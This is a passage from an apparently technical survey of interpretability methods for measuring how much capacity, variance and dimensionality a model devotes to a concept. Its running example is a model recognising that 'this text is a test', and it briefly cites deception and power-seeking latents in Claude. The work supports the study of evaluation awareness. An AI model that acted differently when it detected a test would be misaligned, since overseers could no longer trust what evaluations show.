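Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the reconstruction network on 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs and was 0.9 times as important as the one before it. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10, whose columns shrank to nearly zero. The cutoff fell at about a tenth of the top feature's importance, and the 22 features above it can average at most 8/22, or 0.36, of a dimension each. This matches the budgeting picture, in which the least important features get no capacity and those above the cutoff share it.

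Bal's own phase diagram is less reliable because its capacity formula omits the unit vector from the denominator. When no features are sparse, the diagram shows all 160 features in a 20-dimensional layer as having their own dimension, which is impossible if capacities total at most 20. Without the unit vector, a column with almost no length can score 1, so the 160 probably includes dropped features. At 99% sparsity, every feature in the same layer has a score of about 0.08 and a squared length of about 1.4. Multiplying these two numbers corrects the error and gives 0.11, close to the 0.125 (20/160) each feature would get in an even split.

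Features can appear to share dimensions because training hasn't run long enough. In one of Bal's checks, the network had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so each feature could have its own. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps none did, and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network takes longer to separate them.

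Features can also get different shares even when nothing in the data distinguishes them. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained reconstruction networks on 10,000 features with equal importance and equal frequency, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with columns of substantial length and the other with columns of almost zero length. Since the features are interchangeable, the group each one ends up in must depend on chance, such as the random starting weights. Under the quadratic model, they would all get equal shares at any kurtosis above 3.

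Guo and colleagues explain why a network keeps some features and drops others by comparing the loss from each choice. Keeping a feature causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls as the network gets wider. Dropping it adds the same loss at any width. Above a critical width, the network represents every feature. That width grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features, raising E from 50 to 100 increases the critical width by about 74%.

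When features differ in frequency, narrow layers tend to keep the more frequent ones. Among the represented features, the more frequent ones occupy more dimensions, by a measure close to the alternative definition of capacity. They also have slightly shorter columns, because a feature with less interference needs less filtering, and the column length and the constant before the ReLU adjust accordingly. In the quadratic model, by contrast, length and capacity rise together among features that share dimensions, so a longer column does not always mean a more important feature.

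### When features occur together

Shi and colleagues stress that the exact division and the threshold at k = 3 are specific to the quadratic model with independent features. The trading argument rests on fewer assumptions, but one of them is that extra room never hurts. Features in real text are rarely independent. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, and a network can make use of this correlation.

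Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks represented correlated features at right angles if there was room. With less room, the networks placed the features close together, so that interference from one had the same sign as the other's signal. With even less room, they stored only the combination (a + b)/√2 of two features a and b, which keeps what the features have in common and discards their difference. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

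In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested correlated features on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia dataset, and trained a network with a narrow layer to reconstruct those lists. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very badly. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half the variance in whether "Beatles" was present. Related words supplied the missing signal and improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

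The capacity formula counts this help as interference, so a word like "Beatles" can have a low Cᵢ even when the arrangement is useful. If training moved the word's direction away from those of related words without lengthening its column, its capacity would rise, but its reconstruction could get worse.

A network can recover much of the information about which features are present even when their directions overlap. In a layer of width 1,000, no two months had directions at right angles, but a linear readout still explained 98% of the variance in which months were present. The months' directions formed a circle that matched how often the months appeared together, with January closer to February than to August.

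Arrangements like this are more common in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain the penalty's effect by adding up squared column lengths. Storing 10,000 words separately and filtering out the interference takes a squared length of about 1 per word, or 10,000 in total. Storing only the 1,000 strongest patterns of co-occurrence takes 1,000. One layer can use both strategies, and the balance can differ between groups of words. As the layer got wider, the months moved to nearly right angles while the Roman numerals still overlapped.

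## Applying the formula to a trained language model

A trained language model has no matrix like W that lists its features. To find the capacity devoted to the concept "this text is a test", a researcher has to estimate a direction for it and for every other feature in the layer.

There are three main stand-ins for the missing columns: the vectors for individual tokens in the model's output matrix, the directions of probes, and the decoder columns of an SAE. The choice largely determines the answer. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so for n random directions of length 1,

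Cᵢ ≈ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)/d)

The table applies this to a layer with 4,000 dimensions, using a plausible number of directions for each stand-in.

| Stand-in | Number of directions | Cᵢ if the directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | 50,000 | 0.074 |
| Probe directions | 100 | 0.98 |
| SAE decoder columns | 1,000,000 | 0.004 |

The highest value is about 250 times the lowest, although all three could describe the same layer of the same model.

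### Token vectors

The output matrix has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. To score a token as the next one, the model takes the inner product of that token's row and the model's final activations. These rows are the easiest stand-in to obtain because they are part of the weights.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps in open models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. After scaling every row to length 1, they found that the average squared overlap between two rows was roughly 1 divided by the width. From the overlaps and the row lengths, they concluded that the models are in strong superposition, meaning that each model represents nearly all its tokens in overlapping directions instead of keeping the most frequent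 ones and dropping the rest.

We can infer little from this result about whether some tokens get more room than others. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/width, so an untrained output matrix would give the same figure. With 50,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, each direction gets about 0.074 of a dimension, close to the 0.08 that an even split would give. The shares typically differ from one another by less than 1%, because each denominator is a sum of almost 50,000 small terms.

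Larger differences must come from the lengths of the rows or from groups of related tokens. A row twice as long as the others has a share of 0.24 instead of 0.074, and a row half as long has a share of 0.02. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found that some tokens have ten or more close relatives, often variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", but ten relatives with an overlap of 0.5 each would lower a token's share only from 0.074 to 0.0625. Cᵢ therefore mostly measures length when directions are spread out almost at random.

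Competition between features, which was clearly visible in the toy networks, also becomes hard to see at this scale. If one token gained a whole dimension, each of the others would lose about 0.02% of its share on average, which is too little for anyone to infer the gain from the losses.

Some models have token vectors that are less spread out than this. Guha compared the input embeddings of dozens of open models. In one group, the average cosine between two tokens was close to 0, but in another it was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same matrix for input and output. Even an average cosine of 0.1 would reduce a typical share from 0.074 to about 0.002.

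Such a drop can occur without changing the model's predictions. In a model with a separate output matrix, adding the same vector to every row of that matrix changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A vector a third as long as the rows is enough to produce an average cosine of 0.1. The typical share can therefore be 0.074 or 0.002 for the same predictions, depending on whether such a vector has been added. Subtracting the average row before computing Cᵢ removes this ambiguity.

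The bigger limitation is that the rows of the output matrix correspond to tokens, not concepts. The row for "test" helps the model predict the word "test", but a model could recognise that a text is a test without producing the word. The matrix also describes only the end of the network. Guha suggests that directions in the intermediate layers are separated to a similar degree, but presents this as a hypothesis.

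### Probe directions

A probe provides a direction for a named concept, but researchers can build probes only for concepts they have thought of and collected examples for. With 100 probes in 4,000 dimensions, the overlaps add almost nothing to the denominator, so every concept seems to have a dimension nearly to itself. This is the same error as leaving out features in the pentagon example, on a much larger scale.

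It is also unclear which direction a probe finds. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activations, and its probe vector, which reads the feature out. To read a feature accurately, a probe vector has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation vectors, but it doesn't have to match its own feature's representation vector.

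Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (2, 0) and "happy" has (0.71, 0.71). The probe vectors (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1.41) read out both features exactly. The formula gives "cat" a capacity of 0.89 and "happy" 0.33 when applied to the representation vectors, but 0.33 and 0.89 when applied to the probe vectors. If the probe vectors are scaled to length 1, both features get 0.67. Using probe vectors in the formula can therefore reverse the order of the two capacities or hide the difference between them, even when the probes are exact.

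The method used to build a probe affects which vector it gives. Subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it estimates the representation vector. Heidari and colleagues used this method for evaluation awareness. The weights of a trained classifier are usually closer to a probe vector.

The difference between averages also includes anything that tends to accompany the concept. If 80% of the test prompts and 20% of the other prompts are multiple-choice questions, the estimated direction for "this text is a test" also contains 0.6 times the direction for multiple choice, so a researcher would be measuring the capacity of a mixture of the two.

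### Decoder columns and the size of the dictionary

An SAE's decoder is the closest substitute for W because it provides a long list of directions. Researchers can also take a concept's own direction from a probe and the layer's other directions from an SAE, but the result then depends on both the probe and the SAE.

Cᵢ depends on the lengths of the columns, which can be arbitrary in a trained SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In these SAEs, doubling a column and halving its latent's activation gives the same reconstruction. It also leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged, because the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column.

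When every column is scaled to length 1, capacity depends only on the angles between columns. Multiplying each column by its latent's typical activation would make the lengths meaningful again, but it would also mix capacity with how strongly the latent is active. The variance measures in the next section account for activation strength more directly.

The size of the dictionary has an even larger effect. With a million latents in 4,000 dimensions, the average capacity per latent cannot exceed 4,000/1,000,000, or 0.004. Doubling the dictionary to two million latents halves this limit to 0.002.

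Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer. Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Anthropic has not published the model's width, so the table uses an assumed width of 4,000.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share of latents that were dead | Highest possible average Cᵢ | Highest possible average without dead latents |
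|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 0.0038 | 0.0039 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 0.00095 | 0.0015 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 0.00012 | 0.00034 |

The ceiling for the largest dictionary is 32 times lower than for the smallest, or 11 times lower if dead latents are excluded. A capacity computed from an SAE therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the dictionary's size. Dividing each capacity by the even split, d/n, makes the averages comparable across dictionaries, but not the capacities of individual concepts, because a larger dictionary also divides concepts among latents differently.

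The decoder columns also may not be the directions the model itself uses. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and co-workers, who generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more. Another kind of SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the failure isn't inevitable. It would be hard to detect from the capacities, though, because their average can't exceed 100/3,200, or about 0.03, whether or not the columns match the true directions.

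Interpretable latents don't guarantee that an SAE's decoder columns reflect the model, either. In another experiment, this one on real language models, Korznikov and co-workers froze an SAE's decoder columns at their random starting values. That SAE scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The frozen columns contain no information about the model, so each would have roughly the capacity of a random direction.

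SAEs can also miss concepts that probes find easily. On a model trained on chess moves, Karvonen and co-workers checked how well single latents identified properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for linear probes on the same activations.

### How one concept becomes several latents

Feature splitting is when an SAE uses several latents for what could be one feature. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, who studied a binary property of a name's position in a sentence. In GPT-2 small, an SAE split this property across at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets overlapped little.

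Splitting does not always mean that the model makes finer distinctions. Makelov and colleagues also considered artificial data with exactly two clusters. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the standard training objective than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

Splitting a latent into near-copies inflates a concept's measured share more when the dictionary is crowded. If ten nearly identical latents replace one that had a dimension to itself, each gets a capacity of about 0.1, and their total is still 1. But with a million latents in 4,000 dimensions, each latent's squared interference adds up to 250 times its squared signal. Replacing one latent with ten copies then lowers the capacity per latent only slightly, from 0.0040 to 0.0038, so the concept's total rises almost tenfold, from 0.004 to 0.038, even though only the SAE's description of the concept has changed.

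Absorption is a different failure, in which the latent for a broad concept stays inactive on inputs that already have a more specific latent. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and co-workers found a latent for words beginning with S that stayed inactive on "short". A latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead, and removing that latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter.

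The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because it is usually smaller for one active latent than for two. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles, so each has a capacity of 1. An SAE can store the sum of the two directions in its latent for "short" and switch off the latent for S on that word. The reconstruction is still exact, but the two columns are now 45 degrees apart. When both are scaled to length 1, each has a capacity of 2/3. The measured capacity of "begins with S" has fallen by a third even though the model is the same.

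In a crowded dictionary, one overlap of this size would barely change the capacity. The more serious problem there is that the latent misses part of the concept, so anything computed from its activations will be wrong. In the dictionaries Chanin and co-workers tested, average absorption rates reached about 35% on this spelling task and increased with dictionary size. A researcher who moves to a larger dictionary to find rarer concepts may therefore lose parts of the broader ones.

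Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different latents if their starting weights are set from different random seeds. Leask and co-workers trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different seeds. For 94% of the latents in the first, the second had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The other 6% had no counterpart even by this loose standard, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

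Gerasimov and co-workers found that the latents that fail to reappear mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have weak effects individually, but as a group they lie in a subspace that does reappear. This is possible because many different sets of directions can span the same subspace. One run may span a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another may span the same plane with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

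For a rare concept, one SAE training run might produce a latent whose capacity can be measured while the next produces none. The total capacity of a group of related latents should be more stable, and repeating the measurement with several seeds would show how much it varies. Training a new SAE for every checkpoint would mix this variation between runs with any real change in the model. A later section discusses this problem.

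### Counting latents instead

In a crowded dictionary, the summed capacity of a concept's latents is nearly proportional to their number. Counting the latents would be simpler, and it has some intuitive appeal because a model with fifty latents about laboratory safety seems to represent the subject in more detail than a model with two.

However, the count also depends on how common the concept is. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts generally require a larger dictionary to find a latent for them. A rare concept might have no latent in a dictionary of one million but several in a dictionary of 34 million. The count therefore also depends on the SAE's training text, which determines how often the concept appears.

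Keeping the dictionary size and the text fixed would make counts from different models easier to compare. But an SAE would still assign latents by how much they help it reconstruct the activations at a low sparsity penalty, not by how much the model uses them. Shi and colleagues cite an extreme case from Braun and co-workers, where an SAE devoted 593 latents to the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Beyond the first token of a text, changing the activations along this direction had no effect on the model's output. Another SAE, which Braun and co-workers trained to preserve the output, used two latents for the same direction.

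Counting also requires a rule for which latents belong to a concept. Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variation among the columns using about four components per column, and the researchers interpreted many of the dictionary's latents as combinations of concepts. If a latent combines "exam" with "mathematics", it is unclear whether to count it towards one concept, both or neither.

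Even a correct count can mislead readers about behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. More latents about deception could mean that a model represents stories about liars in more detail.

### Latents that match a direction but never activate

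A latent can point in a concept's direction without responding to the concept. Bal tested this on the toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions, where the true directions can be read from the weights. For each of the 22 features that the network represented, Bal found the SAE latent with the closest decoder column, then presented the feature on its own 500 times and checked whether the latent became active.

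Of the 22 latents, 2 (9%) never activated in a good sparse autoencoder, compared with 17 (77%) in a deliberately poor one. Bal calls these latents causally inert, since removing an inactive latent cannot change the output.

The 77% figure needs some care because Bal writes in the abstract that the inert latents passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90 with the true direction, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17 as passing. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible training procedure, 18 of the 22 features passed the test in the poor SAE, and 3 of the 18 corresponding latents (17%) were inert.

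The two inert matches in the good SAE are more instructive because their cosines were above 0.999. Each involved an opposite pair of features. The SAE used a single latent for both, and since a latent's activation cannot be negative, that latent responded to one feature and never to the other. In the network, each feature in such a pair has a capacity of about 1/2. The SAE has one column where the network has two, so if nothing else overlapped with it, the formula would give that column a capacity of 1. The measurement would then miss that two features share a dimension, which is what capacity is supposed to detect.

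Bal also examined a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using hand-written prompts for 83 concepts. This time Bal compared the latents with probe directions and lowered the required cosine to 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the 7 matching latents was inert. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the formula would have assigned all eight the same capacity.

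These experiments are small, and a rate based on seven latents provides almost no evidence about large models. They do show that a high cosine is not enough to establish that a latent represents a concept. Checking that the latent activates on examples of the concept takes very little computing, so it makes sense to check before measuring the latent's share.

### How many features share the total

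Nobody knows how many features share a layer's total capacity. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features a layer can hold, with a linear readout for each, can grow exponentially with its width if only a few are active at once. For a fixed number of active features, doubling the width roughly squares the number that can fit. Guha adds that features have to share the available directions with the token vectors the model uses for input and output. Each feature's average share of capacity in a real layer could therefore be far smaller than any existing dictionary suggests.

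Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree to measure how many features it holds. The packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can read to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For the layer that stores A as +1 and B as −1, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, provided the features are rare. With a linear decoder, it is 0 if the decoder must explain more than half of each feature's variance.

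Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any of the trained networks in their 2026 survey. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured describe how the token vectors are arranged, not how many features a decoder could recover from a layer, so they do not provide a packing degree. Measuring one would require a list of features, a layer, a set of texts, a required accuracy and a type of decoder.

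Recovering 5,000 overlapping features from a layer of width 4,000 with one decoder would show that the layer's packing degree is at least 1.25. Showing that a layer's packing degree is 1 or less is much harder. A failed attempt to recover the features would not be enough, since another decoder of the same type might succeed, and even a proof that no such decoder exists would apply only to the features on the list.

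## Measuring a concept by its variance and its number of dimensions

Some measures can be computed without a dictionary. Researchers label a set of inputs, record the model's activations on them, and work out how the activations vary with the labels. They can then report how much of the variation in activations is associated with a concept, or how many dimensions that variation occupies.

### The share of variance

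A concept's variance share is the fraction of the variation in a layer's activations that the concept's labels predict. To compute it, subtract the average activation vector from every activation vector, then fit a linear regression that predicts the resulting vectors from the labels. The share is

R² = 1 − (average squared length of the errors) / (average squared length of the vectors)

Suppose a layer of width 2 produces these activations for four texts:

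| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| A test, in French | (2, 3) |
| A test, in English | (2, −3) |
| Not a test, in French | (−2, 3) |
| Not a test, in English | (−2, −3) |

The average activation is (0, 0). The label "test" predicts (2, 0) for the first two texts and (−2, 0) for the others. Every error has squared length 9 and every activation has squared length 13, so "test" accounts for 1 − 9/13, or 31%, of the variance. The language of the text accounts for the other 69%.

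A probe does the reverse and predicts labels from activations. Here it would be perfect, because the first number alone identifies the tests. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that a probe's R² ignores how much variance lies along the directions the probe uses. If the language values were ±6 instead of ±3, the share of variance explained by "test" would fall to 4/40, or 10%, but the probe would still be perfect.

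For a yes-or-no concept present in a fraction p of the inputs, the share is

p(1 − p) × ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / total variance

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. In the example, that is 0.25 × 16/13. If only one text in a hundred were a test, p(1 − p) would be about 0.01 and the share would be 1.7%, with no change in the network. Comparing shares between models therefore requires the same mix of inputs.

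### An easy and a hard feature

In most networks, nobody knows how much each feature matters, so a feature's share of the variance can't be checked against its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem by training networks to compute several independent features, each with its own output.

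The basic network had four hidden layers and took a string of 32 zeros and ones as input (the appendix gives 64). The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but eventually computed both perfectly on new inputs.

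In the network described earlier, from the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard feature explained about 5%.

That 5% was enough to control the hard answer. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations their regression predicted with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input, and changed the other answer only when the shift along the hard direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because its two groups of activations were closer together.

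They also tried keeping only the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions with the most variance. The network got the easy feature right every time with just two components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Anyone who plotted only the top two would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

### Learning order and intermediate steps

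Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed. The hard feature began with the larger share, but soon after the network started learning the easy feature, the easy feature overtook it. Training the easy feature first changed little, because the network learns it first anyway.

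The rest of the gap has to do with how a network can compute the hard feature. One natural way is to count the ones among the four inputs, then check whether the count is odd. Suppose one direction in the layer stores this count, from 0 to 4. Over all 16 inputs, the count averages 2 when it is odd and also 2 when it is even. The label "odd" therefore explains none of the variance along this direction, even though the network uses the direction only to compute the hard feature.

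To account for such intermediate steps, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 input patterns its own label and predicted the activations from these labels. This regression captures any function of the four inputs, including the count. The easy feature doesn't need this control because its label is the same as its input.

When the network learned both features together, a large gap between them remained even with every pattern counted. The gap disappeared only when every pattern was counted and the network had learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature scored slightly higher than the other.

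The control can overstate the hard feature's variance, because it includes any information about the four inputs that the network retains but doesn't use. In the untrained network, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did. The larger figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the variance used for the hard feature.

The experiments also show that the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew most while accuracy on the *hard* feature was improving fastest. Anyone tracking shares during training would have seen the network devote more and more to a skill it already had.

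These growth curves show each feature's variance as a fraction of the total variance at the end of training. A curve that rises by this measure can fall if the variance is instead divided by the total at each point in training. For example, if a concept's variance rises by half while the total doubles, its share of the total falls by a quarter.

### Rarity, position and architecture

Rarer features also get a smaller share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, even though the networks computed all four perfectly. The researchers suggest that a rare feature receives fewer effective updates, so the network learns it later. But some of the difference is arithmetic, because going from 50% to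 10% lowers p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.09. Even with equally long directions, the rare feature would have only 36% of the common one's variance.

In transformers, an answer's position also affects its share of the variance. One set of models were given strings of letters and output eight features of each string, in an order that varied between 128 datasets. Just before the output, features earlier in that order generally had larger shares. The number of possible answers also had an effect. In models trained on simple English sentences, a noun's identity explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

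These biases are hard to correct for because they don't always run the same way. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to name the colour, texture and shape of an object, and both learned colour fastest. Colour had the largest share in plain convolutional networks, but shape had the largest in residual networks, whose layers add to a running total. When the images contained three objects, the residual networks favoured colour and texture instead. In the simple networks, combining dropout (randomly switching off neurons in training) with the Adam optimizer could give the hard feature a slight lead by the end of training.

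All these networks are small and their tasks artificial, so the size of the bias in a large language model is unknown. Even so, the results show that a small share of the variance does not mean a concept matters little, and that a growing share may reflect when the network learned the concept or what else it was learning. Recognising a test may well resemble the hard feature, since it can depend on combining several clues, none of them decisive. A model could rely heavily on such a concept even if the concept's label explained very little variance.

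Later training may still favour concepts with a large share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations, with the easy and hard features equally predictive of the answer. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers leaned towards the easy one.

Large variance shares are also associated with successful steering (adding a concept's direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured a signal-to-noise ratio, S, for 38 datasets of paired desired and undesired answers. S is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the sum of the variances within the groups. When the groups are the same size, the variance share equals S/(S + 2), so the two measures rank concepts in the same order.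 In the four-text example, S is 16/18, so the share is again 31%.

Across six language models, the correlation between S and how strongly steering shifted the models' answers was between 0.69 and 0.82. This seems to conflict with the toy network, where the feature with the smaller share needed a smaller push. A likely explanation is that a low S in a real model often means the estimated direction is wrong. When Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from known directions, S closely tracked how well the estimate matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. S had no detectable relation to the largest overlap between features, as expected if it does not measure how much room a feature has.

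### Concepts that need more than one direction

So far each concept has had a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes when one direction is not enough. The paper allows a feature to have several coordinates and calls it irreducible if no rotation or shift splits those coordinates into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. A dog's breed would also be reducible, because each breed can have its own direction and a dog has only one breed.

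Engels and colleagues grouped similar SAE latents and found that the days of the week, by contrast, are arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Two coordinates specify a point on this circle, and knowing one constrains the other. The activations also varied along a third direction, which determined the circle's size, so the whole structure looks more like a cone.

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Points between the days are also meaningful in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday"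 lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday.

GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, and guessing a day at random would get 7 on average. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly. Finding the dimensions for a concept doesn't show that a model can do anything in particular with that concept.

Some concepts can be represented by a single direction. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) reports that one direction best separated literal from figurative uses of nouns in the later layers of several models, and that using two, three or four directions made the separation worse.

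### Counting the dimensions

The most direct way to count a concept's dimensions is to find the rank of its subspace. To do this, we average the activations for each value of the concept, subtract the overall average, and count the perpendicular directions in which the results vary. For the seven days of the week, the rank is at most six, and it is two if the averages lie on a perfect circle.

A concept with K values has a rank of at most K − 1, so a yes-or-no concept has a rank of at most 1. This method would still find only one dimension for "this text is a test", however much the model learned to represent about tests during training. Labelling the kind of test would allow a higher rank, but the result would then depend partly on how finely the researchers divided up the tests.

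Averages from a limited sample also differ slightly by chance in every possible direction, which pushes the measured rank up to K − 1. Researchers therefore count the dimensions needed to reach some percentage of the variance. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a 98% threshold for a different kind of concept and finds 60 to 70 dimensions, but cautions that the number depends on the threshold and the estimator.

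Another count, intrinsic dimension, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point *within* the concept's shape. A circle has a rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate any point on it. The character counts lie along a curve that also has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but twists through six dimensions.

The extra dimensions let the curve bend, which keeps neighbouring counts apart without long vectors. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. The extra dimensions also let the model rotate the curve for the current count onto the curve for the line's width, and so detect that the line of text is nearly full. A single linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but it doesn't reveal the curve or the rotation.

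When the shape is unknown, an estimator can infer its intrinsic dimension from the distances between points. The Two-NN method, from Facco and co-workers, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, with points spread evenly at small scales, the chance that this ratio exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. Half of the ratios should therefore exceed 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Dividing the number of points by the sum of the logarithms of their ratios gives an estimate of d.

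When applied to raw activations, this method counts everything that varies between the texts, not just the concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai instead applied it to the differences between paired activations. If a concept moved every activation by the same vector, these differences would all be identical and their intrinsic dimension would be 0. For a yes-or-no concept, the estimate may therefore largely describe what else differs between the paired answers. That might be why it predicted steering poorly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.39.

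### Which subspace, and who else is in it

Counting a concept's dimensions also assumes that the concept has only one subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways of estimating a concept's subspace. They measured how well a classifier could predict the concept from inside the estimated subspace and from outside it. For gender in the language model BERT, two methods found different subspaces, each containing all the information a classifier could recover. One of these methods used the weights of an ordinary classifier, and much of the information was also available outside the subspace it found. The model stores gender redundantly, so a subspace that contains everything a classifier needs can still leave out part of the representation.

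Concepts with an open-ended set of values, such as speaker identity, are even harder to measure. Naowarat and colleagues looked for the subspace in which the speech model HuBERT represents who is speaking. Forty dimensions estimated from 40 speakers worked poorly for new speakers, and estimating forty from 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Adding dimensions, up to 700, captured more information about the speaker but also more about speech sounds, and the results showed no natural place to stop. Kinds of test are also open-ended, since a model in use will be given tests unlike any that researchers have labelled.

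*MAxBench* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that recover concepts such as days, years and animals. It requires the recovered shape to also contain examples that were not used to estimate it.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that other features may overlap with the subspace a concept occupies. They consider this less likely for the character count because it is active almost all the time. A rarely active concept with six dimensions could share all of them with other features.

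### Comparing the measures on one layer

Feature capacity, Cᵢ, is a poor measure of the circle of days. If a researcher treats the day as one feature with one direction, its capacity is at most 1, although the days span two dimensions. Treating the days as seven features gives each one 2/7 of a dimension, which makes it look as if the layer had run short of space. Describing the circle by its two coordinates gives two features with a capacity of 1 each. The last two descriptions both give a total of 2, provided that nothing else overlaps with the plane.

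The choice of labels can similarly distort the variance share. If the days are equally common and form a perfect circle, numbering them from 1 to 7 and predicting the activations from that number explains only a third of the variance, while giving each day its own yes-or-no label explains all of it.

Even with suitable labels, the three measures can rank concepts differently. Suppose a layer of width 4 represents the language of a text, the day it mentions, and whether it is a test, all independently and at right angles.

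| Concept | Position in the layer | Variance share | Rank | Cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (French or English) | ±3 on the first axis | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| Day of the week | Circle of radius 1 on the second and third axes | 10% | 2 | 2/7 for each day |
| Test or not | ±0.5 on the fourth axis | 2% | 1 | 1 |

Language has the largest share of the variance, and the day has the highest rank. "Test" has the smallest share of the variance, but it has as much capacity as language and much more than any single day.

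The measures also respond to different changes. If training doubled the length of the "test" direction, its variance share would rise from 2% to 9%, while its rank and capacity would stay at 1. If training instead tilted that direction 45 degrees towards the language axis, its capacity would fall from 1 to about 0.05, because the language signal is much stronger. Its variance share and rank would not change, and a readout along the fourth axis would still identify every test.

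## How allocations change during training

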